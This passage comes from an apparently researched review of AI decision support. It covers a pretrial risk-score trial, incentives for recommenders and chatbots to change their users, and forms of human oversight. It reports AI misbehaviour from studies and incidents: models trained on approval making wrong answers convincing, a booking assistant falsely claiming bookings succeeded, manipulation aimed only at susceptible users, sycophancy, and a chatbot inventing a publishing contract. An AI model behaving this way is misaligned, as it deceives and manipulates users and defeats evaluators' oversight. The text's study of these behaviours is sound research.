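*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA uses a person's age, current charge and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new offence or commit a violent one. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or a "signature bond", which requires no payment. The commissioner (the judicial officer in charge)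 could see the PSA in a random half of first hearings.

Cash bail counts as unnecessary if the person would have behaved well on a signature bond. But if the commissioner requires bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done on a signature bond. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decisions under study determine which outcomes they can see. Looking only at people released on signature bonds would be misleading, since a commissioner who released only the safest few would seem to make almost no mistakes.

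Random assignment provides a way round the problem. Suppose that each half of the trial has 1,000 defendants, and that about the same unknown number in each half, *N*, would behave well on a signature bond. Commissioners without the PSA give signature bonds to 600 of these people, and commissioners with it to 620. They have then imposed unnecessary bail on *N* − 600 people without the PSA and on *N* − 620 with it. Subtracting one from the other removes *N* and shows that the PSA prevented 20 unnecessary bail decisions. In general:

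change in unnecessary bail = −(change in correct releases)

The researchers can observe the opposite error, a signature bond followed by an offence, in both halves. They can therefore estimate how the PSA changed the number of errors without knowing how many errors the commissioners made in total.

The method assumes that the PSA affects defendants' behaviour only through the commissioner's decision. It also assumes that seeing the PSA in one case does not affect how a commissioner decides the next. The researchers analysed only first arrests to make this second assumption more plausible, and they cite earlier evidence for it. Still, a commissioner who sees the PSA in half of their cases may start to look for the same risk factors in the other half. Decisions in the two halves would then become more alike, and the trial would underestimate the PSA's influence.

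No court let the PSA decide alone, so the researchers had to estimate that result differently. Where the PSA recommended a signature bond and the commissioner required bail, the researchers could not know what the defendant would have done under a signature bond. They therefore calculated the best and worst results for the PSA that were consistent with the data.

Commissioners agreed with the PSA's recommendation in 70 per cent of cases when they could not see it and in 76 per cent when they could, but their error rate did not change significantly. The PSA alone would have required unnecessary bail more often than the commissioners did, and so would Llama 3, a language model given the PSA's inputs. The researchers describe these results as an illustration of the method because they had data from only part of the trial.

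The ranking also depends on how someone weighs the two kinds of error. In a preprint with the same title, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) calculated when the commissioners are preferable to the PSA alone. For missed court dates, the commissioners are preferable if unnecessary bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a signature bond that leads to a missed date. For violent offences, they are preferable even if unnecessary bail is only 0.35 times as bad as a signature bond that leads to such an offence.

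Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) summarised the full trial in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new offences, 45 per cent received signature bonds when commissioners saw the PSA, compared with 58 per cent when they did not. Yet 28 per cent of all defendants in the PSA half had new criminal activity on record, compared with 27 per cent in the other half, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

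Danser and colleagues give two likely reasons. The PSA did not distinguish high-risk from low-risk people well in this county, and bail seemed to change the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of those arrested. If that estimate is right, even perfect predictions of who would offend could have prevented few offences.

Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their definition of a correct decision. It counts bail as correct for anyone who would offend on a signature bond, including people who would offend on bail too. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in an analysis of a similar trial in Utah with 9,855 cases. It distinguishes four groups: people whom bail would stop from offending, people who would offend either way, people who would offend in neither case, and people whom bail would push into offending. An ordinary risk score cannot separate the first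 two groups, because both would offend without bail.

In Utah, the judges were harsher than the PSA. They required cash bail against its recommendation in 52.7 per cent of all cases when they could not see it, and in 46.1 per cent when they could. Seeing the PSA therefore improves decisions more clearly the more harm one thinks bail does, and the advantage can disappear if one thinks bail does little harm. The analysis assumes that the researchers had all the information that influenced the judges, which is a stronger assumption than the Wisconsin study makes. It is fairly plausible, because the judges decided from written files without a hearing and the researchers obtained the same material.

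Small effects seem to be common in this field. Dyevre concludes that decision-support tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* attributes the small effect on detention to judges often ignoring the recommendations. But averages can hide larger changes, as Albright's results for Kentucky defendants near the cut-off show.

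### What the three comparisons leave out

The three comparisons assume that the person, the system and the two together are answering the same question. But a system can change the question, as when developers use transfers to intensive care as a stand-in for danger. Suppose doctors used to ask whether intensive care would help a patient and whether the patient wanted it, but once they have the system's score, they mostly ask whether the patient will deteriorate. They may predict deterioration more accurately than before and still make worse decisions, and an evaluator who checks only their predictions will record an improvement.

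An evaluator therefore has to find out which questions doctors ask and which options they consider, with and without the software. The evaluator also has to sample patients, not only decisions, because some patients may never appear on the night doctor's list.

A person's accuracy without the system can also change over time. Suppose that after two years with the software, the doctor in the 1,000-case example is right only 770 times without it, but still 840 times with it. The software now seems to add 70 correct decisions instead of 40, but only because she has become less accurate without it. The colonoscopy studies have conflicting results on whether such losses occur, so a hospital should test doctors' unassisted accuracy before the software is introduced, while they are using it, and after they stop.

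Accuracy and reliance also concern only the person who uses the system. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) objects that research on human oversight concentrates on the professional, such as the judge or doctor. Ji thinks researchers should also ask whether the person affected by the decision can understand, question and reshape it.

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit used "opting" to mean facing a life-changing and largely irreversible decision as one's own, aware of the lives one is giving up. She contrasted it with drifting, in which people commit themselves by small steps without noticing. Ji uses "illusion of opting" for cases where AI preserves the appearance of such a choice but weakens the person's ability to make it. In Ji's opening example, a chatbot spent months praising the poems of a security guard in Guangdong, China. It promised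 him a publishing contract worth 100,000 yuan and sent him to meet an agent, but it had invented both the contract and the meeting.

Ji wants evaluators to ask whether a system acknowledges what it cannot predict about a person's future, and whether its advice suits people who have little money or nobody else to consult. They should also ask whether someone who follows a bad recommendation can later go back and choose differently. A tenant who goes to court on a chatbot's advice, for example, may lose the chance of a cheap settlement.

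The paper makes a philosophical argument and has no data on how often any of this happens. Its central concept fits a student choosing a career much better than a defendant, who does not choose whether to face bail. Ji accepts that families, teachers and markets also shape what people want, so an evaluator would need a comparison to show that AI leaves people worse off. In Utah, for instance, neither the defendant nor a lawyer could speak before the judge's first decision, whether or not the judge saw the PSA, so an evaluator who found that defendants there could not correct mistakes could not attribute this to the PSA.

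Some simpler questions apply to defendants and patients as well as to students. Evaluators can ask whether people knew that software was involved, whether anyone gave them a reason for the decision, whether they could correct a wrong fact, and how long it took to reverse a mistaken one.

### A study that could measure these effects

A group of hospitals could measure both a changed question and a patient's position in a trial of the deterioration score, so evaluators need not limit themselves to accuracy.

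The trial would run for 18 months on 30 wards with stable staff and about 12 doctors each. Researchers would randomly assign ten wards to work without the score, ten to see it immediately, and ten to see it only after the doctor has entered an estimate. Assigning whole wards would avoid most of the spillover that could have affected the Wisconsin trial, where the same commissioner worked both with and without the PSA. The software would also run in the background on the wards that work without the score, so that researchers would know what it would have recommended for every patient.

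Treatment affects who deteriorates, so later events alone cannot show whether a decision was right. Outside doctors would therefore review a random sample of records, containing only what was known at the time and with the score removed, and judge each decision. Deaths and cardiac arrests on each ward would provide a check that does not depend on their opinion. The researchers would add four further measurements in all three groups:

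| Effect | How to measure it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and options | Each doctor writes down, for ten randomly chosen patients, what they want to find out and which options they are considering. Two readers who do not know the ward's group count the options and any mention of the patient's wishes | Before the trial and every six months |
| Skill without the software | Each doctor judges 40 recorded cases with known outcomes | Before the trial, every six months, and two months after the software is switched off |
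| Patients the software overlooks | An outside doctor examines a random sample of patients with low scores | Every month |
| The patient's position | Interviewers ask a random sample of patients or relatives whether they knew what informed the decision, heard a reason and could correct anything | Throughout |

The wards without the score would show how much doctors improve through ordinary experience, and the test after two months without the software would show whether any decline is temporary. With 120 doctors in each group, the trial would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a four-point difference in skill. This assumes that doctors' true accuracy has a standard deviation of six points and is only slightly correlated among colleagues on the same ward.

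Writing down their questions during the trial might make doctors think more carefully, which could reduce the differences between the groups. The trial's eighteen months would also be too short to show what happens to doctors who have used the score since medical school.

Evaluators still have to judge how much a measured effect matters. Suppose the score adds four correct decisions per hundred, but the share of notes that mention the patient's wishes falls from 40 to 25 per cent. No formula can settle whether the hospital should keep the score. The hospital could decide before the trial how large a fall it would accept, so that a good accuracy result does not influence that judgement.

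## When a system's objective rewards changing its user

Some decision-support systems have an influence incentive, meaning that they score higher on their objective if they change their user's beliefs, preferences or behaviour. The objective is the quantity that developers train or set the system to increase. A system can also influence its user without this incentive. The ultrasound scanner gives parents a decision to make, but nobody adjusts the scanner according to what they decide, so its influence on them is a side effect.

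Even a risk score can have an objective that rewards changing its user. Suppose a supplier tries several versions of the deterioration score on live wards and keeps the version whose predictions most often come true. The software counts a transfer to intensive care as deterioration, and a high score makes doctors more likely to order a transfer. A version that doctors follow closely will therefore look more accurate than an equally good version that they question. By keeping it, the supplier unintentionally rewards influence over doctors.

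### A path through the user

Tom Everitt of the AI company DeepMind and several co-authors developed a test for incentives of this kind. In the version by Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, an analyst draws a causal influence diagram. It has one node for the system's decision, at least one for its objective, and others for whatever else matters, with an arrow wherever one thing directly affects another. A system can have an incentive to control something only if the arrows lead from the decision, through that thing, to the objective. For an influence incentive, the path is:

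system's action → user's state → objective

One of their examples is an algorithm that picks posts for a social media feed, with clicks as its objective. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on, so the diagram contains the path.

The definition behind the test compares two cases. Let *U* be the score on the objective and *X* the user's state. Take the best possible policy for the system, and work out the expected score. Then keep the system's action the same, but give the user the state that some other action, *d*, would have produced. The system has an incentive to control the user's state if the expected score changes:

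E[*U* with *X* as it would be under *d*] ≠ E[*U*]

If several policies are equally good, this must hold for each of them in at least one situation that can arise. The definition also covers systems that gain from keeping users as they are, since a system can score lower when people change their minds.

If the diagram has no path, there is no incentive, whatever the numbers, but a path shows only that an incentive is possible. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al., 2021) proves that when there is a path, at least one model fitting the diagram has the incentive, by building a model in which each variable on the path copies the one before. In a real feed, people whose opinions have changed might click exactly as often as before, and the algorithm would then gain nothing from changing their opinions.

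The test doesn't require knowing how the system works inside, which is useful when nobody understands its inner workings well. But it assumes the system can find the best policy, and many systems can't. It also depends on someone drawing the diagram correctly, because a missing arrow can make a risky design look safe.

Carey and colleagues also suggest removing the path by changing the objective, since developers can't stop posts from affecting opinions. Developers could reward the algorithm for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, rather than for actual clicks. That model must not include the effect of changed opinions, so developers might train it on data in which each user saw only one post. Even then, the algorithm may gain from changing something else about users, such as how angry they are, and could choose much the same posts as one that gains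 from changing their politics.

### Serving users or shifting them

A small example shows when an influence incentive starts to matter. A news app recommends stories to a reader with varied interests, and its objective is the average number of clicks. If the app matches the reader's current interests, it gets 0.6 clicks at each step. If it shows angry political stories instead, it gets only 0.4 at first, but the reader develops a taste for them and becomes easier to predict, so the app gets 0.9 at the next step.

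| | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the reader | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Shift the reader | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

An app that counts only the first step should serve the reader, because 0.6 is more than 0.4. An app that counts both steps should shift the reader, because shifting totals 1.3 and serving totals 1.2. Over ten steps, the totals are 8.5 for shifting and 6.0 for serving. If the developers count each second-step click as a fraction *γ* of a first-step click, shifting scores higher when 0.4 + 0.9*γ* is greater than 0.6 + 0.6*γ*, or when *γ* is above two-thirds.

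The definition lets us calculate how much of the score comes from changing the reader. Suppose the app shows the political stories but the reader's tastes stay the same. The app then earns 0.4 from those stories and 0.6 from serving the unchanged reader, for a total of 1.0. The other 0.3 depends on having changed the reader. If changed readers also clicked 0.6 times, this difference would be zero, and the app would have no incentive to change them, even though the path would still be in the diagram.

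The app in the example doesn't need to plan or to represent the reader's mind. A developer who tries many versions and keeps whichever gets the most clicks over a month will tend to end up with one that changes its readers, just as the supplier ended up with the risk score that doctors followed.

### Whose preferences count

The company could defend the app by pointing out that the reader now gets 0.9 instead of 0.6 and is apparently more satisfied. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, take this defence seriously. Most methods for making AI do what people want assume people's preferences stay fixed. If a system can change those preferences, somebody has to decide which ones it should satisfy.

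In the news example, the answer determines which policy is better. Suppose clicks measure how much the reader values the stories. Suppose also that the original reader would have valued the second batch of political stories at only 0.1, and that the changed reader, looking back, values the first batch at 0.9.

| Whose preferences count | Serve the reader | Shift the reader |
|---|---|---|
| The reader's at the start | 1.2 | 0.5 |
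| The reader's at each moment | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| The reader's at the end | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Carroll and colleagues point out that recommenders trained for long-term engagement effectively use the middle row, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. In their example, Bob initially rates exposure to conspiracy theories at −100, but once he believes in them, he rates more exposure at +100. Over a long enough period, the best policy by this measure is always to turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

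Counting only a user's initial preferences can trap the user in them, even though it looks safer. In another example, developers tailor a therapy chatbot to what Charlie wants today. If he approves of unhealthy ways of thinking, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Satisfying initial preferences can also make people miserable. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that could motivate him has to choose between his current preference and the one he would have as a poet.

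The same numbers can describe a harmful influence or a welcome one, so the mathematics alone can't settle such cases. If Bob hated exercise at first but was later glad that an app had led him to take it up, most people would approve of the app's influence. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of the system's objective. Each either rewarded influence that seems undesirable or was so cautious that, in many settings, the only acceptable action was to do nothing. They remain hopeful because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without having a theory of how to do it. But a friend, unlike these systems, usually isn't rewarded when the other person changes.

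### Recommender simulations and three remedies

Researchers have tested remedies mainly on simulated users, because they can look up a simulated user's preferences but can only guess at a real user's. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) represented preferences as directions on a circle. Users started near 130 degrees, but a recommender could get more engagement from users near 80 or 270 degrees, because they chose less randomly there. The researchers built in this advantage deliberately, so the simulation shows what a recommender does when shifting users' preferences increases engagement, but it can't show how often shifting real users' preferences would do so.

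The researchers trained one recommender for immediate engagement and another, by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), for engagement over time. Both pushed users towards the same region, but the long-term one did so much more strongly. The researchers then added a penalty for recommending items that users would not have liked under their initial preferences, or under the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. They treated the random case as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. The table gives the total value of the recommended items under each set of preferences.

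| Recommender | Users' current preferences | Their initial preferences | Their preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender scored best when judged by the preferences it had given users, but by their original preferences, its choices would have been worth nothing to them. The penalty reversed this but reduced engagement by 30 per cent. However, the researchers had trained the penalised version on the sum of all three columns, so its higher scores in the last two show that the training worked and are only indirect evidence that users would be better off. The penalty also worked when they trained the recommender on a model of users learned from past choices, which is encouraging because a company would have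 to do the same.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) remove the incentive to change the user instead of penalising the change. They score each action as if the user's preferences had developed as they would have under some default action. In the news example, if the default is serving the reader, showing political stories now scores 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0, while serving the reader scores 1.2. The app no longer gains from changing the reader's preferences, so it should serve the reader over any number of steps.

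Their toy example shows how this differs from forbidding change. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way round, because it gets no reward for pushing. It still takes the short path if the person has fallen in by accident. Similarly, a news app with such an objective would adapt to a reader whose tastes had changed for reasons other than the app's influence.

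In a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even a policy that recommended articles at random moved preferences somewhat, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Accurate recommenders moved preferences faster because they showed people the same topics more often. Removing a system's incentive to change its users therefore still leaves side effects, which can be large when people are easily changed. Over more than one step, experiments alone also can't measure the effects the method requires, so developers need a trustworthy simulation or strong assumptions about people.

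The finding about random recommendations is a problem for the penalty too. If random content also moves people, a company that uses it as the "natural" baseline accepts the influence of that content and penalises only departures from it. In the 2022 simulation, random recommendations moved users in the opposite direction from the trained recommenders.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that both remedies ignore what the user thinks of the change. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them. He would welcome a recipe app that changed his taste, but a system that penalises preference shifts would avoid changing it. Ashton and Franklin propose that recommenders learn people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about their own preferences, such as wishing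 they didn't enjoy a film. A recommender could also ask for consent before showing content likely to change someone's tastes, somewhat as film ratings warn viewers in advance.

Their argument is short and includes no experiment, and they concede a weakness. A system could aim to change users' meta-preferences first and then get consent for everything else. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, which would make this harder, but nobody has measured how much harder. Asking users is still the only one of the three remedies that can distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones. A company could remove the incentive where possible and ask users about the changes that remain.

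### Training on users' approval

Chatbots can have influence incentives within a single conversation. Developers commonly ask people to rate or compare a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then train the chatbot to earn higher predicted ratings. An answer can earn a good rating by being useful. It can also do so by making the user believe it is useful:

answer → user's beliefs → rating

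In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed that training of this kind can make answers more convincing without making them more correct. They trained language models on reading-comprehension questions and programming tasks, then gave people between three and ten minutes to judge whether the models' answers were right. After the models were trained, the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. The researchers hadn't told the models to mislead anyone, but rewarding answers that evaluators would accept had, in part, taught the models to make wrong answers convincing.

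In the same year, Marcus Williams and colleagues trained chatbots directly on the approval of simulated users. A booking assistant learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, and a therapy chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in users who welcomed the encouragement. When only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else. A tester who tried it as a typical user would have found nothing wrong. Adding safety training, or using another model to filter out bad examples, helped in some settings but only made the manipulation subtler in others.

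Both experiments used models that are now far behind the best ones, and the users in the second were language models. But a similar problem appeared in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had weakened the signal that had been keeping flattery in check. Before the release, users in a small trial had liked the update, although some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings, so its explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

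Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy. It can occur without an influence incentive, because an answer may earn its rating by pleasing the user as they already are, with any effect on their beliefs being a side effect. Sycophancy can also appear when no one rewards approval. In 2025, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues trained five language models to sound warmer. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and they became more likely to agree with false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad.

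Still, sycophancy does change people. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who received sycophantic answers about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated these answers more highly and were more inclined to use the chatbot again. A company that trains its models on such ratings or on repeat visits therefore rewards answers that harden people's positions.

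### Disempowerment in real conversations

Experiments like these can't show how often such things happen in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for them in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. That explains their access to the conversations, but it is also a reason to want independent replication.

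The researchers call a person disempowered in a situation when their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. Loss of skill counts only if it leads to one of these. Since a transcript seldom reveals someone's true values, the researchers mostly measured whether the conversation could have distorted a person's beliefs, judgements or actions. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations and another graded the rest from "none" to "severe", so that the researchers did not have to read people's chats. In a check against human graders, more than 95 per cent of the model's grades were within one level, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

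Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 a day. Moderate and severe cases together were much more common in conversations on personal topics. They made up about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5 per cent of those on health, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development.

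In the conversations that could distort beliefs, Claude agreed too readily more often than it invented facts, which was rare. In one group of severe cases, users described being watched or stalked, and Claude treated ordinary coincidences as proof. In other conversations, it called a user's partner "toxic" or wrote messages for the user to send word for word. Users usually asked for these responses and seldom objected.

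Sometimes the harm was visible in the conversation. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. In another 0.018 per cent, users seemed to regret something they had done, such as sending a message Claude had drafted. Some later said "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message may never return to tell the chatbot, and someone with a false belief doesn't know that it is false.

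Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of user-rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. When the researchers tested a model trained to predict which answers people prefer, it sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher, even though its developers had designed it to reward helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. These ratings give developers reason to be cautious about training on short-term approval, but they don't show that such training caused the behaviour in the December conversations. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and people may like these conversations for reasons unrelated to disempowerment, such as getting a clear answer at a bad time.

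Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations over the year, particularly after May 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but the researchers do not attribute the rise to them, because the mix of people giving ratings may also have changed.

### AI against skilled persuaders

A system's incentive to influence people matters only if it is able to do so. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first released in June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI's ability to persuade with that of highly skilled people. In three of their four experiments, people in Britain rated a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about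 something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | How much more AI achieved (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their average improved by about one point, which could be chance, and AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

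Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It answered in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and cut its messages to the debaters' length, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also reduced its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups of human and AI persuaders, those who made more claims changed more minds. Because the limits changed speed, length and the number of claims at once, the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered.

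The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did, and people's sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). A tenant or a patient would find it hard to check an adviser that makes 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, even with a phone.

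In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI increased donations by 21 pence on average and the canvassers by about 7.

Most of these effects had faded when the researchers contacted people again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared too. A single conversation therefore has little lasting effect. An adviser people talk to every day may have more, but nobody has yet measured this. The experiments also took place between strangers, in text, with pasting disabled. A doctor talking to a patient she has known for years might be more persuasive than a champion debater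 typing to a stranger.

The researchers had instructed the AI to persuade, so the results show what current models can do when given that task, but not whether a chatbot would try to persuade people because its own objective rewarded it.

### Persuasion, manipulation and intent

A workable distinction is that persuasion offers reasons a person can weigh and reject, while manipulation changes the person by bypassing or exploiting weaknesses in their judgement, in a way they have not agreed to. Neither the size of the effect nor the accuracy of the facts separates the two. A chatbot could push a tenant towards court using only true statements, by leaving out the likely costs. The AI in the political experiments falls between persuasion and manipulation because it gave people reasons, but too many and too quickly for most of them to weigh.

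Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum think it does. Ashton and Franklin side with Claire Benn and Seth Lazar, who think people can be manipulated even when they know it is happening and how it works. Their view seems right for many apps, whose users can describe how the endless feed keeps them scrolling but go on scrolling anyway. It also means that disclosing an influence may not be enough to make it acceptable.

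Ashton and Franklin suggest that manipulation is deliberate, and some laws that ban manipulation also refer to a system's purpose. For software, "deliberate" needs a definition that doesn't depend on consciousness. Farquhar and colleagues treat influence as intentional when the system has an incentive to control the user's state and does influence it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes an incentive, which concerns what the best policy would gain, from an intention, which concerns why the system adopted the policy it has. For example, a news app might show angry political stories only because it learned to copy human editors. It has an incentive to change its readers, since its clicks will rise as they change, and it does change them. But it doesn't intend to, because the change isn't the reason it chooses those stories.

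Transcripts aren't enough to answer that question. When Claude tells a frightened user that the surveillance is real, its words would be the same whether training had rewarded approval, the model had learned to agree from human writing, or the user had spent an hour steering it there. Observational data also lacks a comparison group, and some of these users might have sent an equally regrettable message after talking to a friend.

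An experiment can do better by changing the system's objective. Developers could train two otherwise identical copies of a chatbot, including user ratings in the objective of only one, and then compare how each treats people who are easy to sway and people who aren't. If only the copy trained on ratings singles out the easily swayed, the ratings are the cause. Such selectivity is stronger evidence of what a system is optimizing for than flattering replies, however many there are. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained were selective in this way, manipulating the users who would reward it and leaving the others alone.

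## Oversight as control

Control-based oversight prevents harm only if somebody notices a problem, judges it serious, chooses a response and carries it out in time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening, after which the overseer returns to monitoring to see whether the response worked.

A weakness at any step limits the whole loop. Suppose a radiologist notices 70 per cent of a program's dangerous errors, recognises the danger in 80 per cent of those, and acts in time on 90 per cent of the ones she recognises. She prevents harm in about half of the cases (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9). A perfect way to intervene would raise this only to 56 per cent.

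Gaube and colleagues compare monitoring to detecting a faint signal in noise. An overseer who acts on slight evidence catches more errors but also interferes more often with correct outputs, so hospitals have to weigh missed errors against needless interference when they decide what to tell staff about stepping in.

### Approving, monitoring and setting the terms

The programmer with the AI agent could control it by approving each command before it runs. The programmer could also watch the agent work and stop it if something looks wrong, or decide in advance what it may do, for example by giving it a copy of the database and no access to the original.

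*Human Control over Automation* (Koulu, 2020) lists the names European policy documents use for such arrangements: human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes a similar scheme, with roughly corresponding names, that Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini developed for autonomous weapons.

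| Form of control | Names | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each decision | Human in the loop; denied autonomy | Time to examine every request | Approval becomes a habit |
| Monitoring with power to intervene | Human on the loop; supervised autonomy | Harm that develops more slowly than a person can respond | The person notices too late |
| Setting the terms of use | Human in command; boxed autonomy | Foresight about what could go wrong | Nobody anticipated the situation |

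Approval works best for a few important decisions, since a long series of harmless requests leads to approval fatigue. Monitoring works only if the person can stop the agent in time. If the agent can delete a table in two seconds and the programmer needs ten to read the command and press stop, monitoring won't prevent the deletion.

Overseers may also expect a system to alert them when it reaches its limits. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that many systems cannot do this. It cites a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, so a driver relying on a warning would have reacted too late.

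Limits set in advance work even when the overseer isn't paying attention. They can also determine when a person has to approve an action. Amoroso and Tamburrini propose "if-then" rules that set the type of human control a system needs based on what it is doing, where and how. The programmer's rule might let the agent edit a test copy freely but require approval for any change to customers' records.

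### Making a decision or correcting one

*Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) distinguishes first-degree oversight, in which people help to make decisions, from second-degree oversight, in which people can only correct decisions already made. A doctor who reads a risk score and then chooses a treatment exercises first-degree oversight, because her judgement can change the initial outcome. An auditor who examines last month's decisions, or a panel that hears appeals, exercises second-degree oversight.

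At Meta, the owner of Facebook, moderators judge some of the posts that software flags, and a separate Oversight Board hears appeals. In 2022, the board restored a cartoon about the Colombian police that the company's partly automated system had removed.

People can also shape decisions they never see. For example, whoever sets the probability of fraud at which a bank rejects a card payment affects every payment near that threshold. Laux therefore argues that developers should take on some oversight duties where a system changes so much that its users could not oversee it effectively alone.

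Human oversight has different weaknesses before and after a decision. A doctor has usually seen the software's answer before she decides, and may be short of time. An appeals panel has more time, but it reviews only the decisions that somebody challenges. An applicant whom a recruiter's software ranked 312th probably doesn't know there is anything to appeal. Auditors can look for patterns across many applicants, but they may be lenient with a company that could hire them again. Laux suggests rotating auditors, but acknowledges that frequent changes would make it harder for them to gain experience.

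Whether a person is involved in a decision also affects which laws apply. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company might avoid the restriction by having an employee sign off on the software's recommendations. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole by ruling that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

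The EDPS similarly proposes that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, organisations should treat the system as if it were deciding by itself. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. The EDPS says officers made the final decisions but frequently followed the rating, though it gives no figure for how often.

### Tracking reasons and tracing responsibility

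Someone can approve every decision and still have little control over what happens. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018) therefore set two conditions for meaningful human control. They started from the debate about autonomous weapons but meant the conditions to apply more widely, for example to self-driving cars.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. "System" here includes the staff and procedures around the software. Suppose a patient has refused intensive care. The hospital's system tracks that reason if the refusal reliably prevents a transfer, whether through the software, a form or a nurse, but not if a high risk score leads to a transfer anyway.

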